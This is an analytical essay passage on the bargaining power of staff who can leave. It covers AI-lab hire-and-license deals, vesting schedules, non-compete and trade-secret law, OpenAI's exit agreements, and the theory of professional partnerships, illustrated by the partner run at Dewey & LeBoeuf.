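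Several of these researchers went back to a company they had left or joined one of its biggest competitors. The people who left OpenAI to start Thinking Machines could leave the new company just as easily. A start-up's founders are easiest to lose when a larger lab already has the computing power and colleagues they need.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Since 2024, several large technology companies have used hire-and-license deals to take a start-up's key people with its investors' agreement. The larger company offers jobs to the founders and the employees it wants most, and pays the start-up a fee for a license to its technology. The license lets the people who move use that technology without being sued for stealing secrets. It is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology too. The start-up passes much of the fee to its shareholders and carries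 on with whatever staff, customers and assets it still has.

The investors are paid even though they cannot stop the founders from resigning, partly because the start-up owns its technology and could sue a competitor that used it without permission. The founders usually own shares too, and may want to raise money from the same investors again. The fee is partly a payment for things the owners could still withhold.

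Microsoft made an early deal of this kind with Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 it hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, Microsoft's payment was about $650 million, including $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to take legal action over the hiring, and investors would recover their money with a modest gain. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

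Google's deal with Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, followed in August 2024. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. Their departure did not change Google's decision, but three years later Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back. About 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees went with them. The deal bought out investors at about two and a half times the company's 2023 valuation. The remaining staff kept the product running, but the company stopped trying to train the largest models itself.

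When key staff leave, those who stay can do badly. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, for about $3 billion. When that plan fell through in July 2025, Google hired about 40 of Windsurf's people, including the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and his co-founder, Douglas Chen, in a deal worth $2.4 billion. Roughly half of the money reportedly went to investors and half to the people Google hired. Many of the roughly 250 remaining employees stood to get little or nothing. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. It promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds and immediately own shares they would otherwise have had to wait for.

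Cognition reportedly paid about $250 million. On these figures, the people and license that Google obtained accounted for about 90 percent of the combined price, and the company, with its customers and most of its staff, for less than 10 percent. This split probably overstates how much of a software start-up's value leaves with its people, because Google's money also paid for future work and for the right to use Windsurf's technology, and a company that has just lost its founders cannot bargain for long. Still, a buyer of Windsurf's shares who failed to keep those 40 people would have lost a large part of what it had paid for.

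The sums have continued to grow. In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a non-exclusive license with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the deal at $17 billion, while other reports put it at $20 billion. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia. Investors had valued Groq at about $7 billion, and it still operates independently and sells cloud computing, according to *规避反垄断审查？英伟达被美司法部调查* (Xu, 2026). In August 2026, Nvidia was planning to pay $6 billion to license models from Poolside, another AI start-up, and to hire more than 100 of its employees.

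Staff did not force owners to reverse a decision in any of these deals. The owners agreed and took the money, but their agreement was worth less because they could not stop people from leaving. The Windsurf deal shows that a small group may hold most of the bargaining power. The founders' freedom to leave threatened the jobs of the other 250 employees.

### Regulators and the hiring of whole teams

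American law requires companies to notify the government before large mergers, but a non-exclusive license combined with job offers does not normally require notice. In September 2026, the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The deal included hiring Groq's founder (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026).

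Xu reports that the department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal, and that it may find no wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission, the other American competition authority, has also begun to examine whether companies design such deals to escape review, as its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have asked both agencies to investigate several of these deals. Nvidia defends the Groq deal as a success for American innovation.

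In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that the team Microsoft had hired from Inflection, together with its know-how, amounted to a business. Hiring the team could therefore count as a merger under British law, though the authority then cleared the deal. It concluded that Microsoft had acquired an important part of the organization without buying the legal firm, which is close to the distinction Rajan and Zingales draw between the two.

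Stricter rules on hiring a competitor's staff could give some power back to owners. Microsoft's open offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 frightened the board because the staff could have accepted it at once. If a company needed approval before hiring most of a competitor's researchers, those researchers might have to wait months with no guarantee of a job. Enforcement after the hiring would be less effective, because a court with the power to cancel a license or order the sale of a factory still cannot make Ross and Madra return to Groq.

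### Why successful leavers are a biased sample

Anthropic is famous because it succeeded. Most teams that leave and fail attract little attention, and teams that considered leaving but decided they could not manage alone attract none. Suppose ten teams leave their employers, and one rebuilds all the value it used to produce while the other nine each rebuild a tenth of theirs. On average, the teams rebuild 19 percent, but anyone who has heard only of the successful team would estimate 100 percent.

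The people who leave to start companies also differ from those who stay. *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?* (Groysberg, Nanda and Prats, 2007) found that star analysts were more likely than other analysts to start their own firms. The stars' firms were also more likely to survive, according to a summary from IESE Business School, which describes the sample as analysts at 24 leading American investment banks. Their survival is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary analyst or researcher could do. Hire-and-license deals are even more selective, because the buyer picks the people it expects to be valuable in their new jobs.

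The bias can also make people look less portable than they are. An analyst who tops the rankings has probably been lucky as well as skilled, and is likely to slip the next year even without changing banks. If banks tend to hire analysts just after their best years, some of the decline that Groysberg and his coauthors measured would have happened anyway. Comparing analysts who moved with stars who stayed removes part of this problem, but only if those who stayed had been equally lucky.

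The deaths studied by Azoulay and his coauthors avoid this bias, because nobody chose when to leave. But the study measures only what colleagues lose, since a scientist who has died cannot rebuild anything. Drexel's collapse comes closer to a good test, because its staff had to leave whether or not they were ready. The largest group described in that case failed within three years. However, Kirsch had picked its members himself, and one failure at a struggling British subsidiary proves little about the rest.

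When researchers threaten to leave, they and the board have to estimate what they could build elsewhere without waiting for better evidence. If both sides think mainly of Anthropic's success, the researchers may threaten to leave even when their new firm would probably fail, and the board may give in.

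## Contracts and deferred pay that hold people in place

Researchers who expect to do well elsewhere may still stay if they would lose enough by leaving. An employer can increase that loss by granting shares that they forfeit if they resign, or by using contracts that limit where they can work next and what they can say. These terms worsen an employee's outside option, which is the best she can get by leaving. But courts refuse to enforce some of them, and a rich competitor can compensate her for others.

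### Shares that arrive over four years

Technology companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, gradually. Under the usual schedule, no shares vest during the first year, called the cliff, and a quarter vest at the end of it, according to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. The rest typically vest over the next three years.

Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million in shares on these terms, and the share price doesn't change. The last column shows what she would forfeit if the lab gave her another $4 million in shares on each anniversary and she left just before the next grant.

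| She leaves after | She keeps from the first grant | She forfeits from the first grant | She forfeits in total with yearly grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 1 year | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| 3 years | $3 million | $1 million | $6 million |

Vesting is poor protection against a competitor with more money, because the competitor can pay her whatever she would forfeit by leaving. If she has only the first grant, that is $3 million after one year and $1 million after three. The competitor will pay if it expects her to be worth that much more than her salary. It can also pay in its own unvested shares, which give her a reason to stay there.

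Buying out a whole team is much more expensive than buying out one person. If 700 researchers would each forfeit shares worth $3 million by leaving, a competitor would need $2.1 billion to compensate them. Microsoft could afford that, but most start-ups could not.

Unvested shares also stop keeping people at a company if they expect it to collapse. In the earlier example, a researcher with a guaranteed job elsewhere, worth 60 to her, left if she put the probability of a mass departure above 44 percent. If she also had unvested shares, worth 30 if most colleagues stayed and nothing if most left, she would leave only if she put that probability above 58 percent.

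But if the competitor also promises her 30 in cash, leaving is worth 90, and she will go if the probability is above 33 percent. She is easier to hire than before she had any unvested shares, because the competitor has replaced a risky asset with a safe one.

### The pay contest of 2025

In 2025, Meta and Google were recruiting AI researchers with pay packages of more than $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by AllMind. Few researchers had unvested shares worth close to that much, so a competitor offering such packages could easily replace what they would lose by leaving.

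OpenAI responded by giving new employees their shares sooner. It shortened its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). In December, OpenAI told staff it was removing the cliff altogether. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). AllMind reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on stock awards that year.

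Without a cliff, the researcher in the example could leave after six months with $500,000 instead of nothing. Carta suggests that OpenAI considered this a smaller risk than failing to hire her. She would still forfeit $3.5 million by leaving, so removing the cliff reduced her incentive to stay but did not eliminate it.

### California's ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or starting a competitor for a fixed time after she leaves, typically one or two years. A higher salary offer doesn't release her from the clause, so a competitor may also have to pay her old employer. The telecommunications company Nortel paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive Nortel wanted as its chief executive.

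OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where noncompete clauses have been void since the 1870s. California courts also reject contracts that penalize competition instead of forbidding it. In 1965, for example, the state's supreme court struck down a retirement plan that stopped paying former employees who joined a competitor. An ordinary vesting schedule avoids this problem because the employee forfeits the same shares wherever she goes next.

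California courts have also refused to enforce promises not to recruit former colleagues, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *California Noncompete, Nonsolicitation Ban Impacts Businesses Outside State*. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. A start-up's buyer can therefore stop its founder from immediately starting another, but cannot restrict an engineer who was only an employee in the same way.

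The California Legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023) extended the state's ban on noncompete clauses to contracts signed in other states. An employer that tries to enforce a void clause now commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages and legal fees. The legislature complained that California employers were still asking staff to sign void clauses. These clauses can still deter staff from leaving if they don't know the law.

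The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-compete clauses nationwide in 2024. It estimated that these clauses covered about 30 million workers, or one in five. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and in September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. Its chairman argued in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the agency had never had the power to make such a rule and should challenge abusive clauses case by case. The FTC formally withdrew the rule on February 12, 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026). The states therefore still decide whether non-competes are enforceable, and most enforce those that a court considers reasonable.

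### Whether the ban made Silicon Valley

Silicon Valley once had a serious rival in Route 128, a cluster of technology companies outside Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both regions, attributed Silicon Valley's greater success to a culture in which engineers changed jobs often and took their know-how with them. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argues that the law came before this culture. Massachusetts courts enforced non-compete clauses. Of ten decisions there on emergency requests to enforce one between February 1994 and July 1996, employers won eight.

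In Gilson's account, a company would do best by keeping its own engineers while hiring everyone else's. But if every company did this, know-how would stop spreading and all of them would suffer. Companies were unlikely to agree to let engineers leave freely, since each would have been tempted to cheat. California's ban on noncompete agreements, passed almost a century before Silicon Valley existed, happened to solve this problem. Early Silicon Valley employers sued engineers who left, and accepted the departures only after the lawsuits failed.

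This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a comparison of two regions that differed in many other ways. Michigan provides better evidence of how non-compete clauses affect individual careers, because its law changed by mistake.

### The Michigan experiment

Michigan banned non-compete clauses in 1905. In 1985, the legislature repealed the ban as part of a general reform of antitrust law, apparently without realizing it. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mention the repeal, and a lawyer who practiced there at the time recalled, "We backed our way into it." Employers could suddenly enforce existing non-compete clauses, for reasons unrelated to how often people were changing jobs.

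Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patents to measure the effect. A patent usually names the inventor and the employer, so they could detect a job change when an inventor's next patent named a different company. They compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in ten states that still did not enforce the clauses, including California, before and after 1985, so that they would not attribute a general decline in moves to Michigan's new law. Their 2008 draft covers 98,468 inventors with 372,908 patents.

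In the draft, inventors in Michigan who did not work for car companies became 19.8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to those in the other states. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, later put the fall at 8.1 percent. Even by the larger figure, about four fifths of the moves would still have happened. The number of moves rose more elsewhere than in Michigan, where it did not clearly fall.

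The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow technical specialties, since the clause barred them from the employers most likely to want them. A researcher who knows how to train large AI models is in much the same position. She could write ordinary software for a bank, but the bank would probably pay her far less than another lab would.

Much of the effect of non-compete clauses seems to come from fear of being sued. Marx interviewed 52 inventors in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs had left the field. None of those who left the field had been sued. Many people also have little choice about signing. In a survey of engineers, nearly 70 percent of those asked to sign had already accepted the job.

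In a field experiment, Cowgill and Freiberg varied the terms of about 14,000 offers of short-term work from two finance firms. Removing the non-compete clause raised moves between the firms by 30 to 57 percent, and they found no sign that this leaked confidential information. But the workers were freelance recruiters, who presumably knew fewer valuable secrets than AI researchers do.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes led companies to spend more on research but produce fewer patents. The extra spending fits the property rights theory, since a company has more reason to invest when employees can't leave with the results. But fewer inventors changed jobs, and the drop in patents supports Gilson's view that an industry gains when know-how spreads.

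### Paid to wait in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than reasonably necessary. British employers also use long notice periods, and they can put a departing employee on garden leave, which means paying her to stay at home until her notice runs out. During that time she remains an employee and cannot start her next job.

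Some senior DeepMind researchers face a full year of paid garden leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defended its terms as standard. According to TechSpot, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president at Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape a notice period. He had an interest in the matter because Microsoft competes with DeepMind for the same people.

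A year's wait can weaken a researcher's job prospects. Gilson notes that in fast-moving industries, technical knowledge more than a year or two old has probably lost most of its competitive value. By the time she returns, other labs may have discovered what she knew, and a start-up that needs her now may have hired someone else.

But an employer that puts a researcher on garden leave still loses her work. If 100 researchers resigned together, DeepMind could delay their arrival at a competitor, but it would have to pay them for up to a year while its projects went without them. The delay would make a threat to resign less attractive to carry out, but carrying it out would still damage the company almost as much.

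### What leavers can take in their heads

A researcher who is free to join a competitor still can't legally give it her old employer's trade secrets. Most states have adopted some form of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. An unpublished method for training a model could qualify. The researcher can use her general skills and knowledge of the industry in her new job.

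Gilson considers trade secret law a weak barrier to changing jobs. A court would struggle to separate a lab's secret method from the judgment a researcher developed by using it. The employer has to prove that she used or disclosed the secret, which is slow and expensive, and the lawsuit may expose the secret to more people. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also forbids judges to keep someone from a new job merely because of what she knows.

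Suing can also hurt an employer's reputation with the people it wants to hire. When 11 programmers left the database company Informix for its competitor Oracle in 1997, Informix sued all of them. Oracle used billboards and newspaper advertisements to advise Informix to "Hire programmers not lawyers."

Trade secret law protects model weights and code much better than it protects experience, which is what Anthropic's founders took with them from OpenAI. Evidence of a download is easier to find than evidence of what someone remembers, and a judge can order copied files returned.

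### Recruiting colleagues before resigning

Senior executives have less freedom than other employees to organize a joint departure. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Glen, a legal publisher's president who had secretly agreed to run a new division for a competitor, Matthew Bender. Glen helped draw up a list of 14 colleagues to recruit, with their current salaries and what the competitor should offer them. When the head of the parent company came to discuss raises that might keep the editors from leaving, Glen suggested postponing half of the money and promised to report any raid.

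In December 1961, Glen resigned with four other senior people and 12 editors. The court ruled that he had breached his duty to the company and that Bender was liable for helping him. It did not object to the editors taking better jobs. It also accepted that an officer may prepare to compete before resigning and need not always tell the company, but Glen had misled his employer and used its confidential salary list against it.

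Under the Restatement of Agency, a legal guide quoted in the decision, employees may normally agree among themselves to leave and compete. But a court may rule against key officers or employees who agree to leave at the same time without giving the company a chance to hire and train replacements.

An outsider has more freedom to recruit. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), two lawyers had left a firm and taken six of its employees and 144 of its clients. Before leaving, they printed confidential details of 2,200 clients and erased computer files. The Supreme Court of California upheld damages of $150,000 against them. But it held that merely recruiting another company's employees is lawful if they are free to quit, and that the company can recover damages only if the recruiter did something independently wrongful.

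### Whether a court could have stopped OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's directors probably could not have stopped the joint departure their staff threatened in November 2023. Any non-compete clause would have been void, and the staff were free to resign. Microsoft's public offer to hire them was lawful under *Reeves* unless Microsoft had also done something wrongful. Its license to OpenAI's technology would also have made a trade secret claim harder to win.

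The directors might have had a claim against executives who helped organize the departure. Altman and Brockman had already left, but Murati was still a senior executive when she discussed the timing of the staff's letter with Altman and signed it. Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, imposes strict duties of loyalty on officers too, and the California court quoted a Delaware decision in its ruling against Glen. Unlike Glen, Murati and her colleagues told the board in writing what they might do. A judge could also have seen the letter as an attempt to save the company rather than to help a competitor.

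Even a strong legal claim would have taken too long to help OpenAI's directors, who had a few days. The publisher's editors resigned in 1961, and more than four years later the Supreme Court of California sent the case back for a new trial on damages. The directors also wanted their staff to stay and work under a new chief executive, which no court would have ordered.

The directors of a London lab would have been in a stronger position, because English courts can enforce notice periods by forbidding people to work for a competitor until they end. Microsoft could not have been sure of having the whole team at work within weeks. But the directors would still have had a lab full of people who refused to work for them.

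### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, former employees revealed that OpenAI had been using shares differently. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that April, the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticize it. According to a statement reprinted by Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, he understood from the paperwork and OpenAI's messages that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. He refused to sign, although this was pay he had already earned, unlike the unvested shares in the earlier example.

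Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, says OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his cliff, with almost $1 million in equity at stake. It offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he declined. He believes the company dismissed him for sending the board a memo about its weak security, while OpenAI said he had leaked information. Whoever is right, his case shows why a new employee might be afraid to annoy her managers before the cliff. OpenAI later said it wanted to remove that fear.

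The threat to vested equity did little to stop people from leaving, since they could sign the agreement and go. But it could make a joint departure harder to organize. If those who have already left can't explain why, a researcher who objects to a decision may wrongly conclude that they left for better pay and that few people agree with her.

After the news site Vox published some of the documents in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change its paperwork. Later that month, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the promises not to criticize it. Zvi objected that saying the company did not intend to enforce an agreement was weaker than revoking it.

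On June 4, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking the labs to stop using such agreements to suppress concerns about risk. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous, evidently because they still feared retaliation even after public criticism had made the company back down.

### Shares as a reason to fight the board

Shares that vest over time give employees a reason to stay, and also a reason to oppose a board that would make the company less valuable. OpenAI's staff had such a reason to oppose their board in 2023, when Altman's dismissal put a sale of their shares at risk. Once shares vest, employees can leave without losing them but still have an interest in the share price.

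Suppose the researcher with $4 million in shares has been at the lab for a year when the board makes a decision that halves the share price. Her shares would be worth $2 million if she stayed until they had all vested, but only $500,000 if she left now, so she has a strong reason to stay and try to reverse the decision. If all her shares had already vested, the decision would cost her $2 million whether she stayed or left. She would have just as much reason to object, but her shares would no longer keep her at the lab. She could protect herself from the board's next decision by selling them, which is easier if they trade on a stock market.

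A lab could separate the two effects by deferring cash instead of shares. If it promised her $1 million in cash at the end of each of the four years, she would have the same reason to stay, but a board that delayed a profitable model would not reduce her pay, as long as the lab could still afford to pay her. This would suit a board that may have to put safety ahead of profit. Deferring cash is harder for a young lab, which has little cash to promise and usually wants its staff to care how much the company is worth.

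## Giving ownership or votes to the people who can leave

Vesting and restrictive contracts make leaving harder. A firm can also give the people who might leave some formal control, so they have less reason to fight its owners. In a professional partnership, the senior practitioners own the firm and choose its managers. Most large law and accounting firms work this way, and so do some leading consulting firms.

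Hart and Moore's model implies that indispensable people should own the assets they work with. This may not fully explain partnerships, because software companies also depend on skilled people, and outside investors own much of that industry.

### Why professionals own their firms

In most American states, professional rules forbid nonlawyers to own any part of a law firm. But Morley (2022) points out in *Why Law Firms Collapse* that partners usually owned law firms before the rules required it.

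The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered a more general explanation in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). A firm's workers, customers, suppliers or investors could own it, and Hansmann argued that ownership tends to go to whichever group makes the total cost lowest. That total includes the owners' costs of running the firm and the cost of dealing with everyone else by contract. Owners have to supervise managers, bear risk and agree with each other. Agreement is difficult in a factory where machinists, drivers and clerks want different things. Law partners do similar work for similar pay, so they can govern themselves more easily.

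Hansmann disagreed with other economists who had suggested that professionals own their firms because nobody can supervise them properly. He argued that law firms monitor their lawyers closely, down to the hours they bill.

In *Sharing Among the Human Capitalists* (1985), Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin asked why some law firms paid partners by seniority instead of by the business each brought in. They argued that sharing profits works as insurance, because a lawyer can't spread risk across many careers the way an investor can across many companies. Suppose a merger lawyer brings in $3 million in a boom and $1 million in a slump, and a bankruptcy lawyer does the reverse. If they split the total equally, each gets $2 million every year.

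Sharing also tempts partners to work less, demand a bigger share or leave. If the merger lawyer brings in $3 million every year and her partner brings in $1 million, sharing equally costs her $1 million a year. She will stay only if her clients are too loyal to the firm to follow her. The arrangement therefore depends on low portability, even though the partners own the whole firm.

### Quality that clients cannot see

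Levin and Tadelis (2002) argue in *A Theory of Partnerships* that partnerships reassure clients who can't judge the work they are buying. The following example uses their model with illustrative numbers.

In this example, 1,000 lawyers each do work worth between 0 and 100 a year, with values spread evenly across that range. Each could earn 60 elsewhere, and a firm has fixed costs of 4,000. Half the time, clients can observe the average quality of a firm's lawyers and pay for that. The rest of the time, they pay for the quality they expect.

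A corporation hires any lawyer who brings in more than the 60 she costs. A lawyer worth 50 brings in 50 when clients can judge the firm and about 73 when they can't, because they pay for the average quality they expect. She brings in about 62 on average, so the corporation hires her. It keeps hiring until it reaches lawyers worth 47. Clients foresee this and pay less, so the corporation would do better if it could promise to be choosier.

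Partners who split profits equally use a stricter test. A newcomer must bring in at least as much as each partner already gets, which is 70 in this example. Hiring a lawyer worth 58, who would bring in 69, would raise the firm's total profit but reduce each partner's share, so they turn her away. They hire no one worth less than 60, which happens to create the most value overall.

| | Clients can always judge quality | Clients can judge it half the time |
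|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Hires 400, makes 4,000 | Hires 533, makes about 3,100 |
| Equal partnership | Admits 283, makes about 3,300 | Admits 400, makes 4,000 |

The profits in the table are what remains after fixed costs and after everyone has received the 60 they could earn elsewhere. When clients can always judge quality, the partners are too selective, so the corporation does better. The partners' reluctance to share helps the firm when clients often can't judge quality.

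Equal sharing breaks down if the best partners can earn more elsewhere. Each partner in the example gets 70, so one whose work is worth 100 would leave for a competitor offering 80. Levin and Tadelis think this may be why American law firms have moved toward paying partners for what they bring in. They cite Gilson and Mnookin's observation that large companies had begun hiring partners from major firms as in-house lawyers. This gave partners another place to work and gave clients staff who could judge the quality of legal work, and both changes reduced the advantage of equal partnership.

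Unequal shares may be an improvement in any case. In the model in Picariello, *Organizational Design with Portable Skills*, a corporation wastes talent by putting some gifted people on routine work. They learn less there that a competitor would pay for, so they are cheaper to keep. For example, a law firm might keep a promising trial lawyer in the back office. Partners who share the profits in proportion to what they produce would rather put her in court. An AI lab could waste talent in the same way as the corporation by assigning a gifted researcher to internal tools that no other lab uses.

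### Training successors, and selling out

Clients also rely on partners to train the next generation, which is hard to require in a contract because good mentoring is hard to measure. Morrison and Wilhelm argue in *Partnership firms, reputation and human capital* that partnerships solve this by making partners' stakes hard to sell. A partner must stay until clients have found out how good she is. Unskilled people therefore don't want to become partners, because their poor work would damage the firm's reputation before they could sell their stakes. So a partner who wants to sell her stake when she retires needs skilled successors, which gives her a reason to train them.

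She loses much of that reason if she can sell her stake to the public. In 1970, the New York Stock Exchange relaxed rules that had stopped its member firms from going public. Investment banks then went public in waves, ending in 1999 with Goldman Sachs, the last of the largest banks to do so. *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (Morrison and Wilhelm, 2008) attributes this pattern to technology that made the bankers' own skills less important, leaving partnerships with less to protect.

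Levin and Tadelis mention different causes, including larger capital needs and bankers who changed jobs more often. If Morrison and Wilhelm are right, outside owners took over once they depended less on particular people. But if greater mobility was an important cause, outside owners took over just as those people were becoming harder to keep. Both changes happened over the same decades, so we cannot separate their effects by timing alone.

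Partners also have a reason to sell. In Gans's model of founders who sell their firms, people with essential skills can bargain for a share of the profits whether or not they own the firm, while outsiders get nothing unless they own it. Outsiders are therefore willing to pay more for ownership than insiders are. Partners who are about to retire may also outvote younger ones who would rather keep the firm.

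Ownership may affect how carefully a firm handles risk. When the investment bank Bear Stearns went public in 1985, an analyst regretted the change because partners were "putting their own money where their mouths are". His or her reasoning is plausible, but *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms* (2026) finds virtually no research on how the change affected investment banks' main job of screening companies for investors.

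### Professional firms with outside shareholders

Partner ownership suits only some kinds of professional firm. *Determinants and Performance Effects of the Allocation of Ownership Rights* (2008) examined 119 large and medium-sized consulting firms. Who owned them depended on how much capital they needed, how standardized their services were, how risky the business was and how large the firm was. These factors fit Hansmann's approach because they affect practitioners' costs of owning a firm.

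Advertising agencies depend on their staff, yet outside investors own many of the largest through publicly traded groups such as WPP and Omnicom. The management scholar Andrew von Nordenflycht studied American agencies in *Is Public Ownership Bad for Professional Service Firms?* (2007) and found no general disadvantage for publicly owned ones in either performance or creative work.

This counts against a simple reading of the claim that owners depend on people who can leave, since shareholders can evidently do well from a firm full of them. But the study is observational, so agencies that expected to do badly under public ownership could have stayed private. It also measures results rather than who makes the decisions, and an agency could perform well precisely because its shareholders never overrule its creative directors. Saatchi and Saatchi's shareholders did overrule their chairman, and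 were worse off for about a year as a result.

### Why partners run

When partners own the firm, there is no outside owner whom staff might defy, but partners can still leave each other. Partner ownership can even make a mass departure more likely.

Suppose a law firm has 100 partners who each bring in $2 million a year after paying their own assistants, and it owes $50 million a year in rent, interest and pensions. Each partner gets $1.5 million. If 20 leave, the other 80 still owe the $50 million, so they get about $1.38 million each. If 30 more leave, the last 50 get $1 million each. A partner with an offer of $1.4 million elsewhere would stay at first but leave after the first 20 did. Her departure lowers the remaining partners' pay, which leads someone with a slightly worse offer to leave too. A salaried lawyer at the same firm has much less reason to leave, as long as the firm can pay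 her salary.

Morley calls this a partner run, by analogy with a bank run. He reviewed 37 collapses of large law firms since 1988 and reports that almost no large firm has ever reorganized its debts in bankruptcy and survived. Many of the 37 firms were still profitable when they closed, and on average their profits and revenue had barely fallen in the final year. Morley explains in TalksOnLaw's *Why Law Firms Implode* that even a profitable firm is in effect losing money if its partners could earn more elsewhere.

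Sixteen of these firms lost an average of 11 percent of their partners in the six months before they closed, while similar healthy firms showed no such rise in departures. The figure, which seems low for a run, leaves out many partners who left in the last weeks, because the database records a move only when the partner appears at her new firm.

A run typically begins when a senior partner who brings in a lot of business sees that profits will have to fall. She may try to change how the firm is run, lose the argument and leave with her team and clients. Her fellow partners can outvote her, but they can't make her accept the result. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem on a larger scale, except that here the people with the votes are her colleagues and co-owners.

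The first to leave also tend to be the partners the firm most needs to keep. A partner who brings in much more than she is paid can easily get a better offer, while an overpaid partner will find it hard to move. As good partners leave, those who remain can demand more to stay, and the firm has to take that money from somebody else.

American law makes the problem worse. Lawyers' professional rules forbid non-compete clauses and require a firm to return a departing partner's capital. In 2010, its last full year, the law firm Howrey paid departed partners more than $113 million out of revenue of $262 million. Firms can spread these payments over several years, but many that collapsed had not done so.

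Bankruptcy law also puts partners who stay at a failing firm at a disadvantage. A court can take back profits that a firm paid to partners while it was insolvent, but generally not wages. If a firm becomes insolvent a year before it files for bankruptcy, a partner who stays to the end may have to return a year's profits, while one who leaves ten months before the filing risks only two months' worth. Under another rule, partners who stayed until a firm dissolved had to share what they later earned from its unfinished cases, but those who left even a day earlier did not. The highest courts of New York and California have since ended that rule for work billed by the hour.

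### Dewey and LeBoeuf

Dewey & LeBoeuf, a New York law firm formed by a merger in 2007, had 1,300 lawyers in 26 offices. *Collapse of New York law firm reflects wider crisis* (Daniels, 2012) reports that 200 of its 300 partners left in the few months before mid-May 2012. The firm filed for bankruptcy later that month.

Dewey had grown by hiring partners from competitors, including nearly 40 in little more than its last year, the ABA Journal reported. Two came from Howrey, which had just collapsed. Dewey used guaranteed pay to attract and keep its stars, which widened the gap between them and everyone else. Observers cited in the ABA Journal's *Are Dewey's Problems Unique?* said this destroyed the sense of shared purpose that had once helped partners get through bad years.

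Many people blamed Dewey's collapse on debt. Stewart (2012), in *Dewey's Collapse Underscores a New Reality for Law Firms*, described a "toxic combination" of borrowing, guarantees and faltering revenue, and put the borrowing at about $225 million. Robert Gordon, a legal historian at Stanford, suggested in Fortune's *Dewey's decline and the rise of high-risk Big Law* (2012) that other firms had also taken on debt and promised pay they couldn't deliver.

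Morley considers debt less important than it looks, because many companies survive with far more. He also points out that many of Dewey's guarantees went to existing partners who had threatened to leave. One of them, Morton Pierce, had his pay raised from $5 million a year to $8 million and demanded a $60 million lump sum to stay. The guarantees were therefore partly a result of the run. But the explanations are compatible, because debt is part of the $50 million that the remaining partners have to cover in the example above. The more a firm owes, the faster each departure reduces everyone else's pay.

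Morley's best evidence that ownership matters is Slater and Gordon, a British and Australian law firm with outside shareholders. It became insolvent in 2017 but kept paying its lawyers' salaries while it negotiated with creditors, and it survived. However, the American ban on restricting lawyers' departures does not apply in Britain or Australia, so limits on leaving may also have helped the firm survive. With only one case, we can't tell whether those limits or outside ownership mattered more.

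Partners at Dewey had shares and votes, but they still left. Ownership gave them a reason to care about the firm, and also a reason to leave before the other partners did once they expected it to fail.

### Seats on the board without ownership

A company can give its workers votes without making them owners. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' side can normally break a tie, however. Many smaller companies must give workers a third of the seats.

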